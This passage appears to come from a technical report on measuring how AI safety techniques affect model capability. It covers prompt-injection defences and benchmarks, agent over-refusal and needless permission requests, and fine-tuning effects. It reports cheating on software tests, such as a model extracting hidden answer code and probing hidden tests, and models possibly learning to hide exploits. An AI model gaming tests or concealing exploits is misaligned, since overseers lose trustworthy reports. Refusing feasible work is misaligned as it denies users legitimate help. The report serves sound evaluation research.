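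Little evidence exists on how well models correct their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own reasoning errors without outside feedback, while a far more accurate model corrected 16.7%. Agents with tools get outside feedback, so they may do better. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones.

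Recovery also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, limits and scoring. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that saves checkpoints of both the conversation and the environment. Agents that could return to an earlier state completed more tasks than agents in the comparison harnesses. A developer who changes the harness and the safety technique together can't tell which one changed the score.

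### Running the comparison

Both arms need the same harness, tools, token limit and time limit, unless the technique itself changes one of them. Differences slip in easily. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist malicious instructions in the data they read, tested its own final models with room for 32,768 tokens and the undefended model with room for 16,384. On a long task, the undefended model could fail just because it ran out of room. (If the technique makes the agent write more, the developer also needs a comparison at equal cost.)

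Each model should attempt every task several times, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The developer then compares the treated and control models task by task. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) matches each treated response to a control response with the same scenario, language, system instructions and seed. It computes confidence intervals by resampling whole families of related scenarios, so that five translations of one request don't count as five independent tests. It also scores ordinary tool use separately from harmful tool use.

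*AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 learned guardrails to a coding agent and compared 300 runs on 100 tasks with paired runs of the agent alone. Reviewers found that the guardrails made 129 runs safer, and that 55 runs, or 18%, left some harmless work undone. The main remaining problem was that the agent gave up on feasible work after a guardrail triggered.

Some losses of this kind would occur without any guardrail. If an agent completes a task on 80% of its attempts, the first attempt will succeed and the second will fail in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs. The reviewers tried to judge which losses the guardrails had caused. A developer can check such judgments by also comparing two runs of the control agent.

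As with single questions, the developer should record why each run failed, adding categories for a needless request for permission and an early stop. SecOPD includes an audit of this sort for 46 mathematics problems that the undefended model solved and the defended model did not:

| What went wrong | Problems |
|---|---|
| The final answer belonged to an unrelated problem | 20 |
| The answer was right, but the scorer rejected it | 12 |
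| The model did not finish its answer | 10 |
| The reasoning was wrong | 4 |

Only 4 of the 46 apparent losses came from worse reasoning. On agentic tasks, evaluators also have to log needless refusals separately from justified ones. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) does this with fixed checks on policy and authorisation, and uses a language model to judge the cases those checks can't settle.

Testers need to be especially careful in handling a model's requests for permission. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, under its default prompt, often put off payments when the instructions left something out. Attackers had no success in those trials, partly because the agent did so little. The experimenters then used a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. This lets the benchmark run, but if a safety technique's main drawback is that the model asks more questions,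 such a prompt will hide it.

A better test keeps the product's own prompt and adds a simulated user who answers the agent's questions. The developer can then count the questions and judge how many were necessary, since the technique may be meant to make the agent ask before actions such as deleting a directory.

### Defences against prompt injection

Much of the evidence comes from studies of defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. The standard test since 2024 has been AgentDojo, which has 97 harmless user tasks: 16 in banking, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel and 40 in office work (*PromptArmor*, 2025). The benchmark compares the final state of the simulated accounts and files with the correct one.

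AgentDojo scores how well an agent completes its tasks, both with and without an attack. The score without an attack is the cleaner measure of a safety technique's side effect on capability. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in some AgentDojo attacks, the planted text replaces information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no agent could complete the task.

Early defences against prompt injection appeared to reduce a model's general capability very little. Two of them, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune a model to ignore instructions inside data. Their developers had a judge model compare the defended model's answers with those of an older reference model, and the defended and undefended models won about equally often. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that two models can both beat a weak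 reference even when one is worse than the other. On seven language tasks with known answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.65 without a defence, 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

Those were still question-and-answer tests. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applied SecAlign to the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and added agentic tests. The score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%. On AgentDojo without attacks, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% (58 tasks) to 6.2% (6 tasks). On WASP, a test of web navigation, it fell from 62.2% to 45.9%.

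The researchers traced much of the collapse to where SecAlign's training examples put the planted instruction. It came at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the system message also contains instructions, so the user's request comes last, and the model often returned nothing. The repaired method puts about half of the planted instructions at the start and trains on the model's own answers.

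| Training answers written by | Position of planted instructions | MMLU | AgentDojo utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No defence) | | 86.3% | 59.8% |
| The model itself | End only | 82.1% | 15.5% |
| An older OpenAI model | Start or end | 85.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | Start or end | 85.8% | 57.7% |
| The model itself | Start or end | 85.9% | 84.5% |

Two of these models have the same MMLU score, but one completes 15 of the 97 agentic tasks and the other completes 82, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed this difference.

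The 84.5% is also well above the undefended model's score, but this gain seems limited to one model. In the logs, the undefended Llama often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop. The fine-tuning removed both faults for unknown reasons, and a placebo run might have done the same. With the same method, Qwen3-4B completed one fewer of the 97 tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout each completed two fewer.

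AgentDojo understates how much some defences reduce an agent's capability. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's tasks take 3.5 steps on average and that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan. It introduces 60 tasks that average 7.1 steps. All of them require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

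| Defence | How it works | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53 | 60 |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with delimiters | 55 | 58 |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30 | 33 |
| PIGuard | Screens tool outputs with a classifier | 10 | 12 |
| Progent | Updates the agent's access to tools during the task | 7 | 13 |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8 | 2 |
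| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0 | 0 |

Several of these defences had kept most of the agent's utility on AgentDojo. CaMeL can't complete a task whose later steps depend on what the agent finds, and PIGuard's classifier misclassifies helpful instructions as attacks. Spotlighting caused no measurable loss of utility, but it reduced the rate of successful attacks on GPT-4o only from 38% to 28%.

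AgentDyn changes task length, replanning and helpful instructions at once, so its results don't show what length alone does. Li and colleagues also chose tasks with the features that these defences handle badly. A developer whose agent only pays bills from a fixed list would probably see smaller losses in capability.

Even the older benchmark can show a large loss of utility with a newer model. *AutoDojo* (2026) put PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and utility on AgentDojo without attacks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The benchmark's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, so a developer would lose 35 points of utility to stop attacks that mostly failed anyway.

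### Safety-tuned agents and their untuned versions

Safety fine-tuning for agents shows a similar gap between easy and hard tests. *AgentAlign* (2025) trained models on harmful agent requests paired with refusals and on examples of harmless tool use, and reported no loss of capability. On the harmless tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark, a Qwen model's score rose from 53.4% before the training to 64.2% after it.

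Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on the same 18,749 examples and used harder tests. BFCL Multi-Turn checks whether a sequence of tool calls leaves a simulated system in the right state, and API-Bank checks whether the calls themselves are correct.

| Qwen3-4B | Before | After AgentAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on the researchers' own benchmark | 44% | 91% |
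| BFCL Multi-Turn | 64% | 17% |
| API-Bank | 86% | 65% |

They conclude that the model had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. The scores alone don't distinguish refusals from badly made calls, and training on thousands of answers in another model's style could by itself have harmed tool use. A placebo run on only the harmless examples would help tell these causes apart.

The same researchers tried two methods that need no training. Filling the conversation with up to 20 examples of refusals lowered the average score over seven models by 4.3 points on BFCL Multi-Turn and 2.4 on API-Bank. When the agents first completed up to 20 ordinary tasks, average scores barely changed (+0.1 and +0.6), while safety on the researchers' own benchmark rose by 9 to 52 points across models. Adding conversation before a task therefore doesn't have to reduce capability, and the content of the refusal examples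 probably caused much of the loss.

Some techniques appear to make agents more capable. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports that agents completed more authorised work with a plug-in that adjusts their reasoning, in all ten combinations of model and harness it tried. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports 94.6% on harmless tasks for a trained 14-billion-parameter model and 75% for the untrained one. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) claims only that its technique caused no loss, with GPT-5 completing 99% of harmless tasks. The first two results come from tests that the same teams wrote. AgentAlign's apparent gain disappeared in a harder test by other researchers, so these results need the same check.

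### Scoring runs that cheat

Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a fault in it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

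METR reports results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

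METR considers none of the three measurements robust. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

A safety technique that stops cheating could therefore appear to cause a huge loss of capability. Here are invented results for 100 tasks, with one attempt each.

| | Control run | Treated run |
|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 50 | 55 |
| Passed by cheating | 20 | 0 |
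| Failed | 30 | 45 |
| Score if cheating counts as success | 70% | 55% |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 50% | 55% |
| Score if cheating runs are discarded | 62.5% | 55% |

The technique appears to lower the score by 15 points, raise it by 5 or lower it by 7.5, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting cheating as failure in both arms is the best default, because a program that passes the tests without working is useless to the user. This method can still make the technique look better than it is, because the control model may have been able to solve some of the 20 tasks it cheated on and cheated because that was easier.

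To measure that ability, the developer can fix the faulty tests and run both models again. If the control run now solves 8 of the 20 tasks, its score rises to 58%, while the treated run stays at 55%. The technique has then raised honest success under the original conditions by 5 points but reduced the underlying ability by 3. Both numbers belong in the results, along with the rate of cheating. If a test can't be fixed, an instruction not to exploit the fault may work instead, as long as both models receive it, since METR believes that prompt wording affects how much a model cheats.

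All of this depends on catching cheating equally well in both arms. If the technique only teaches the model to hide its exploits, the undetected ones will count as honest solutions and the technique will seem to improve capability. METR similarly worries that a future model with fewer visible faults may just have learned to evade detection. Reviewers should therefore not know which model produced a run, and the scorer should include some tests that the agent cannot access.

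### Few long tasks and costly runs

Few long tasks are available for testing. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. If a technique changes the outcome of one of those five, the score on them moves by 20 percentage points. More attempts at the same five tasks would show how reliably the model solves them with and without the technique, but not how the technique affects performance on other long tasks.

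Cost also limits the number of runs. The AgentGuard runs averaged about 16 cents each, so 300 pairs cost roughly $96. If a long software task cost $50 per attempt, five attempts at each of 228 tasks in both arms would cost $114,000, not including the cost of checking the logs for cheating. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which compares agents with and without fixed rules on their tool calls, used only 50 of the 391 tasks in one of its datasets because of cost.

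Artificial tasks can fill part of the gap. A program can generate running-total problems of any length, with no risk that the answers were in the training data. Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on these problems is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The problems would show whether a model had become less reliable at each step, but not whether it had started asking for permission.

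A developer can also save the state of a long task at several points and run both models from each one. This gives more comparisons per task and avoids rerunning the early steps. This method misses errors that the treated model would have made before the saved point, so a few complete runs are still necessary.

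## Testing again after further fine-tuning

Few people use a model exactly as a safety technique leaves it. Developers follow pretraining with post-training, and companies that download an open model often fine-tune it on their own documents before using it. Training that a developer or user does after the technique, for another purpose, is called downstream fine-tuning. It can shrink, enlarge or reverse the technique's side effect on capability, so a score taken straight after the technique is an unreliable guide to the model that people will use.

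OpenAI's midtraining study and Tice and colleagues both gave every model the same further training before testing capability, so their results already include the effect of that training for one recipe each. A developer who releases a model for others to adapt also needs to know how easily the model learns new tasks.

### Three quantities from one pair of learning curves

Suppose insurance companies will fine-tune the model to sort claims into categories. The developer fine-tunes the treated run and the control run on increasing numbers of labelled claims and scores both on claims that neither has seen. The results below are invented.

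| Fine-tuning examples | Control run | Treated run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 39 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 45 | −7 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| 4,000 | 68 | 60 | −8 |
| 8,000 | 74 | 68 | −6 |
| 16,000 | 77 | 74 | −3 |
| 32,000 | 78 | 77 | −1 |

Let C(n) and T(n) be the scores of the control and treated runs after n examples, and let n_C(s) and n_T(s) be the number of examples each needs to reach a score of s. The developer can then calculate three quantities:

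immediate difference = T(0) − C(0) = 39 − 40 = −1 point

difference after fine-tuning = T(n) − C(n) = 60 − 68 = −8 points, at n = 4,000

data ratio = n_T(s) / n_C(s) = 8,000 / 4,000 = 2, at s = 68

The treated model scores one point lower than the untreated model both straight after the technique and after 32,000 fine-tuning examples, when both models have learned nearly all they can from the task. Between those two tests, it trails by as much as 8 points. It needs twice as much data to reach the same score, so an insurer that pays $2 per labelled claim would spend $32,000 instead of $16,000 to reach a score of 74.

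The data ratio is precise only where the curve is steep. If the score rises by g points each time the data doubles, an error of e points in the score changes the ratio by a factor of 2^(e/g). Near 4,000 examples, the control run gains about 7 points per doubling, so an error of 1.5 points changes the ratio by a factor of 1.16. At the top of the curve, the run gains 1 point per doubling, so the same error changes the ratio by a factor of 2.8.

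The developer should also run the original capability suite on the fine-tuned models. Learning to sort claims may make a model worse at mathematics, and the safety technique may increase this forgetting.

### Losses that fade, persist or appear late

A loss of capability tends to disappear with further fine-tuning if the technique changed how the model responds but left its knowledge intact. If refusal training makes a model decline some chemistry questions, fine-tuning on chemistry homework will probably teach it to answer them again. A loss is more likely to persist if the technique removed something that the later training doesn't supply. For example, fine-tuning on legal contracts will not restore the biology knowledge that a data filter removed.

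Testing a model right after applying the safety technique misses any loss that appears only after further fine-tuning. In that case, the treated and untreated models score the same at first, but during fine-tuning the treated model learns more slowly or forgets more of what it knew.

If further fine-tuning removes the capability loss that a safety technique caused, it may also remove the safety benefit. Fine-tuning on chemistry homework, for example, may also remove refusals that the developer wanted to keep. The developer should therefore repeat the safety tests on the fine-tuned models, since the capability loss may have disappeared only because the technique no longer works.

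Claiming that a loss has faded also requires testing the change itself. Suppose the difference is −3 ± 2 points before fine-tuning and −1.5 ± 2 afterwards. The first interval excludes zero and the second includes it, but the change is 1.5 points with a margin of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so the results are compatible with no fading.

### Running the comparison

Both models should receive the same examples in the same order and format, with the same number of passes. The learning rate is the exception: as in pretraining, the developer should tune it equally for both models, choosing each model's best rate on data kept separate from the final test. Here are invented scores after 8,000 examples of another task:

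| Learning rate | Control run | Treated run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 70 | 66 |
| 0.00002 | 74 | 69 |
| 0.00004 | 71 | 73 |

The treated run scores 5 points below the control run when both use the control run's best learning rate, and 1 point below when each uses its own best rate. A higher rate may erase more of the model's earlier knowledge, so the developer should report the score on the original suite at the chosen rate.

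The comparison needs several benign tasks. One should be close to what the technique targets, one unrelated to it, and one far from anything the model currently does, such as writing in an obscure programming language. A model can score well on familiar tasks without learning much, so only the distant task is a demanding test of its ability to learn.

Each point on a learning curve needs its own complete run, not a checkpoint from a longer one. Doubling the data from one run to the next keeps the total compute manageable. Six runs from 1,000 to 32,000 examples process 63,000 examples in total, about twice as many as the longest run alone. With two arms, three learning rates and three seeds, one task takes 108 runs, or 60 if the developer tunes the learning rate on only one seed.

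### Models pretrained with human preferences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, using automatic scores for unwanted content from the start. In one series, a classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and in another, software looked for personal information such as names and email addresses.

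The study compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that used these scores. Filtering discards documents with bad scores. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, and the user then prompts the trained model with the "good" marker. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability the model assigns to the words in bad sentences. The other two methods, reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, give more weight to text with better scores.

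The researchers then fine-tuned every model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language tests that cover grammar, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated each fine-tuning run three times. The table gives the average scores.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity series | Personal-information series |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
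| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with no pretraining scored 53.4 after the same kind of fine-tuning, so ordinary pretraining added 18.7 points. In the toxicity series, the reward-weighted method lost about three quarters of that gain. Conditional training lost 0.7 points, about 1.3 standard errors, and reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

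Some losses looked larger before fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues first measured capability by how far each model's word probabilities were from GPT-3's. By that measure, filtering out personal information reduced capability more than any other method, yet after fine-tuning the filtered model came within 0.7 points of the ordinary one on GLUE. The loss may have shrunk during fine-tuning, or the first measure may have exaggerated it, since the team acknowledges that it favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3. Using the same tests before and after fine-tuning would have distinguished between these explanations.

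They also chose the fine-tuning settings on the ordinary model from the toxicity series and reused them for all the other models. This favours ordinary pretraining, so some of the losses in the table may be too large. Because they report only final scores, the results don't show how much data each model needed.

### Better base models that fine-tune worse

The clearest examples of a capability loss that appears only after fine-tuning come from pretraining changes unrelated to safety. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

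After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour, the longer-trained model fell behind, scoring up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Its performance fell to the level of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers averaged three runs and tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the drop.

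They suggest that longer pretraining makes a model's knowledge more fragile. When they added random noise to the weights of small models, the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. They also analysed a simple two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Suppose the network has width d and the noise added to each weight has variance γ². Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the loss but exposes the network to about 2dγ²σ of extra damage from the noise. The net change in the loss after noise is

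σ × (2dγ² − σ)

If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training, only weak features remain to be learned, so each one raises the loss more by making the model fragile than it lowers the loss by adding knowledge.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in their learning rate at the time of saving. Experiments on models with 15 to 90 million parameters removed this difference, and the effect still appeared, though not on every task. With tuned learning rates, very long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task for two of six datasets and worsened prediction of ordinary web text for four. The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

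Performance on the new task can also improve while older abilities get worse. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B to understand images, the model scored higher on image tasks the longer it had been pretrained. But with longer pretraining, the same fine-tuning also did more damage to older abilities, and the final score on PIQA fell.

A single training setting can cause a similar reversal. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Plasticity is their term for how well a model learns from further training. Among billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss than 0.3, but 0.3 gave the best average on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

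A safety technique that changes pretraining could also affect plasticity, so a compute slowdown calculated from pretraining loss may have the wrong sign for the fine-tuned model. However, the longer OLMo-1B run had 30% more tokens, and a technique that adds 1% is unlikely to cause the same problem through length alone.

### Toxic data that makes later alignment easier

Filtering training data can improve a model's behaviour at first but worsen it after further training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. For some models, they added posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. They trained each version with two random seeds.

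They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity, including fine-tuning on instructions, DPO (the training on pairs of better and worse answers described earlier), and steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text to models trained with 10%. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from an automatic rating of the models' responses to ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless prompts. Loss is prediction loss on web text.

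| Later treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Leaving out the 4chan text, if treated as a safety technique, lowers toxicity by 8 points when tested before DPO. But after DPO, the model trained without the text is 11 points more toxic than the model trained with it. Its prediction loss is 0.02 lower both before and after DPO, so the small side effect on capability persists.

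Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it with less damage to other abilities. The steering results fit this account. The model trained without 4chan text needs strong steering to bring its toxicity down to 19.8, which raises its loss by 0.28. The model trained with 4chan text reaches 16.3 with weak steering, which raises its loss by only 0.03.

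On a second set of prompts, the advantage nearly disappears at low toxicity. The model with 4chan text scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the model without it scores 13.3 at 2.88. Every run used the same amount of clean text, so the model with 10% 4chan text trained on about 11% more tokens, which is another possible explanation for its advantage. A run with ordinary forum posts in place of the 4chan text would show how much of the result depends on toxicity.

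Tice and colleagues saw a similar reversal. Their model trained on documents about misaligned AI was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but less misaligned than the control afterward. Filtering out knowledge may work differently from filtering out toxicity, since Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

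### Techniques that resist retraining

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on dangerous material, so some techniques try to make a model hard to train on a forbidden subject. The most obvious possible side effect is that the model also becomes hard to train on anything else. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines success by two conditions. Fine-tuning on the forbidden subject must fail to produce a useful model with the forbidden capability, and ordinary performance at release must stay within a set limit. A model that could learn nothing new would satisfy both, so evaluators also need to test whether the model can still learn harmless material.

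The method first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find which internal units become more active. It then trains the original model to push the inputs of those units well below zero. In that range, a unit's output hardly changes with its input, so little of the training signal passes through. In Qwen3.5-2B, the method reduced the average slope of the selected units by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on ordinary text. The reduction on ordinary text is a reason to expect the model to learn benign material somewhat more slowly too.

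The researchers fine-tuned three protected models and their unprotected controls on economics for two passes. The gap is each protected model's loss minus its control's.

| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Control's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.261 |

Most of the initial loss disappeared after further fine-tuning, and the remaining gap is less than 2% of the control's improvement in each case. The protected models improved more than the controls, but the researchers caution that this reflects the protected models' worse starting points and is not evidence of faster learning. On economics questions, both protected Llama models finished within half a point of their controls. The Qwen model's accuracy fell with and without protection.

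This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one seed, one task and one untuned learning rate. The forbidden material was a set of facts about 20 invented authors, which has little in common with economics. Harmless facts about other authors would be a harder test.

The protection was also modest in this setting. After ten passes of forbidden fine-tuning, the protected Qwen model could correctly complete the last 5.4% of an average answer, compared with 6.9% for the control. The protected model had started lower but gained more, 2.0 percentage points compared with 0.9. A technique that did slow forbidden learning might slow benign learning more than this one did.

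Other defences act during fine-tuning. Some aim to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. One approach adds a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that penalises movement away from the original model. The relevant comparison is between the same model fine-tuned on a benign task with and without the penalty.

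A calculation with one parameter shows why the choice of task matters. Let a be its original value, b the best value for the new task, and λ the strength of the penalty. Training minimises

(θ − b)² + λ(θ − a)²

The minimum is at θ = (b + λa)/(1 + λ), which leaves an error on the new task of

(λ/(1 + λ))² × (b − a)²

With λ = 0.25, the parameter moves 80% of the way to its best value. The remaining error is 0.04 if the best value is 1 unit away and 1.00 if it is 5 units away. Springer and colleagues proved that, in their linear network, a stronger penalty of this kind delays the point at which longer pretraining starts to harm old knowledge, but raises the error on the new task. How much a real model loses depends on how strong the penalty must be to prevent the misalignment. A developer who tests only familiar tasks would barely detect the loss.

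## Whether a small experiment predicts a large model

Most developers can afford repeated training runs with and without a technique only for small models. If the amount of training text grows with the number of parameters, a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train as one with 1 billion. Researchers therefore run the comparison on a small model and assume that the result also holds for a large one. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that a controlled experiment on small models, which they call proxies, can measure a real causal effect precisely, but only for models of that size. Small runs alone can't show whether a large model has the same side effect.

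The side effect can change with model size, because a larger model may have enough capacity to learn refusals without forgetting anything else. It can change with the amount of training, because a long run may use up the text left after filtering. It can also change with the other stages of the pipeline, which may undo the damage or add to it.

### Preference training at seven model sizes

A classic example of a side effect that depends on model size comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. The feedback came from contractors, who chose the more helpful of two replies or, in separate conversations, the more harmful one.

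Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests: MMLU, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, the easy and hard versions of ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TriviaQA. They gave each test zero-shot, with only the question in the prompt, and few-shot, with some solved examples before it. RLHF lowered the small models' zero-shot scores but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. The two large models' few-shot scores stayed about the same. Five of the seven models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a team that tested only those would have reported only a loss. Bai and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating from small models.

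Several features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect of size. Nearly all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models' replies were unlike those the reward model was trained on. Training was also less stable for the small models. Finally, the multiple-choice prompts listed the options explicitly, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

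The control was the plain pretrained model, so some of the gain may come from better handling of the test format. That would explain why the large models gained only on zero-shot tests, since solved examples in the prompt already demonstrate the format to a pretrained model.

In an earlier study from the same company, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues found that modest interventions did not harm the performance of large models. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews this literature, also lists a loss on LAMBADA that did not depend on model size.

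Later work found that large models can lose capability too. Huang and colleagues measured their 31-point drop on a model with 32 billion parameters. When Fu and colleagues trained models on SafeChain, the loss shrank with size for Qwen3 but grew with size for the distilled DeepSeek models.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) found almost no relation between model size and what it calls the safety tax across 17 models (Spearman correlation 0.17, p = 0.52). It defines this tax as the extra share of sensitive questions that a model refuses, not as a loss of general capability, and the models differ in many ways besides size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* relies heavily on the 2022 result but acknowledges in a footnote that nobody knows how far the trend extends.

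### Longer training and other pipelines

Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of text and a filter removes a tenth of them. A small model trained on 20 billion tokens never has to repeat text, but a full run of a trillion tokens must repeat 100 billion. The small experiment therefore can't show any loss from that repetition. The developer can fix this by drawing a random 20 billion tokens from the original text, filtering them down to about 18 billion, and repeating enough of those to bring the total back to 20 billion. Some losses, such as the fragility that Springer and colleagues found after trillions of tokens, appear only in long runs.

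Even at one size, a small change in settings can reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version gave better loss and benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They explain this with the change in test loss after one training step:

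change ≈ −η g_test·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here η is the learning rate, g_test and g are the gradients on the test and training data, and H measures the curvature of the test loss. The first term determines which dataset is better at a very low learning rate, but the curvature term can reverse that ranking at ordinary rates.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training small models at a learning rate far below the usual one. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between the 125-million-parameter model and individually tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. Because the method preserves the order of the datasets but not the size of the differences in their results, it can help a developer choose the less damaging of two filters, but it doesn't measure how much capability that filter removes.

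Later training stages matter as well. Within two model families, *The Alignment Veto* found that the extra refusals increased from instruction fine-tuning to DPO, and again after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. A test run just after instruction fine-tuning would have understated the refusals in the finished model.

### Algorithmic gains that grow with scale

Research on training efficiency offers more evidence about which effects change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied changes that made language models more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. For each change, they estimated the factor by which the new method reduces the computation needed to reach the same loss, which is the inverse of a compute slowdown.

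Gundlach and colleagues mainly compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. At about 10¹⁵ FLOPs, a modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. At a lower target loss, which takes more computation to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and adding other improvements, they estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times.

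Most of the smaller changes, such as new activation functions, normalisation methods and optimisers, saved less than a factor of two, and the savings stayed roughly constant over the model sizes tested. If safety techniques are like these changes, most of their side effects would carry over from small models to large ones.

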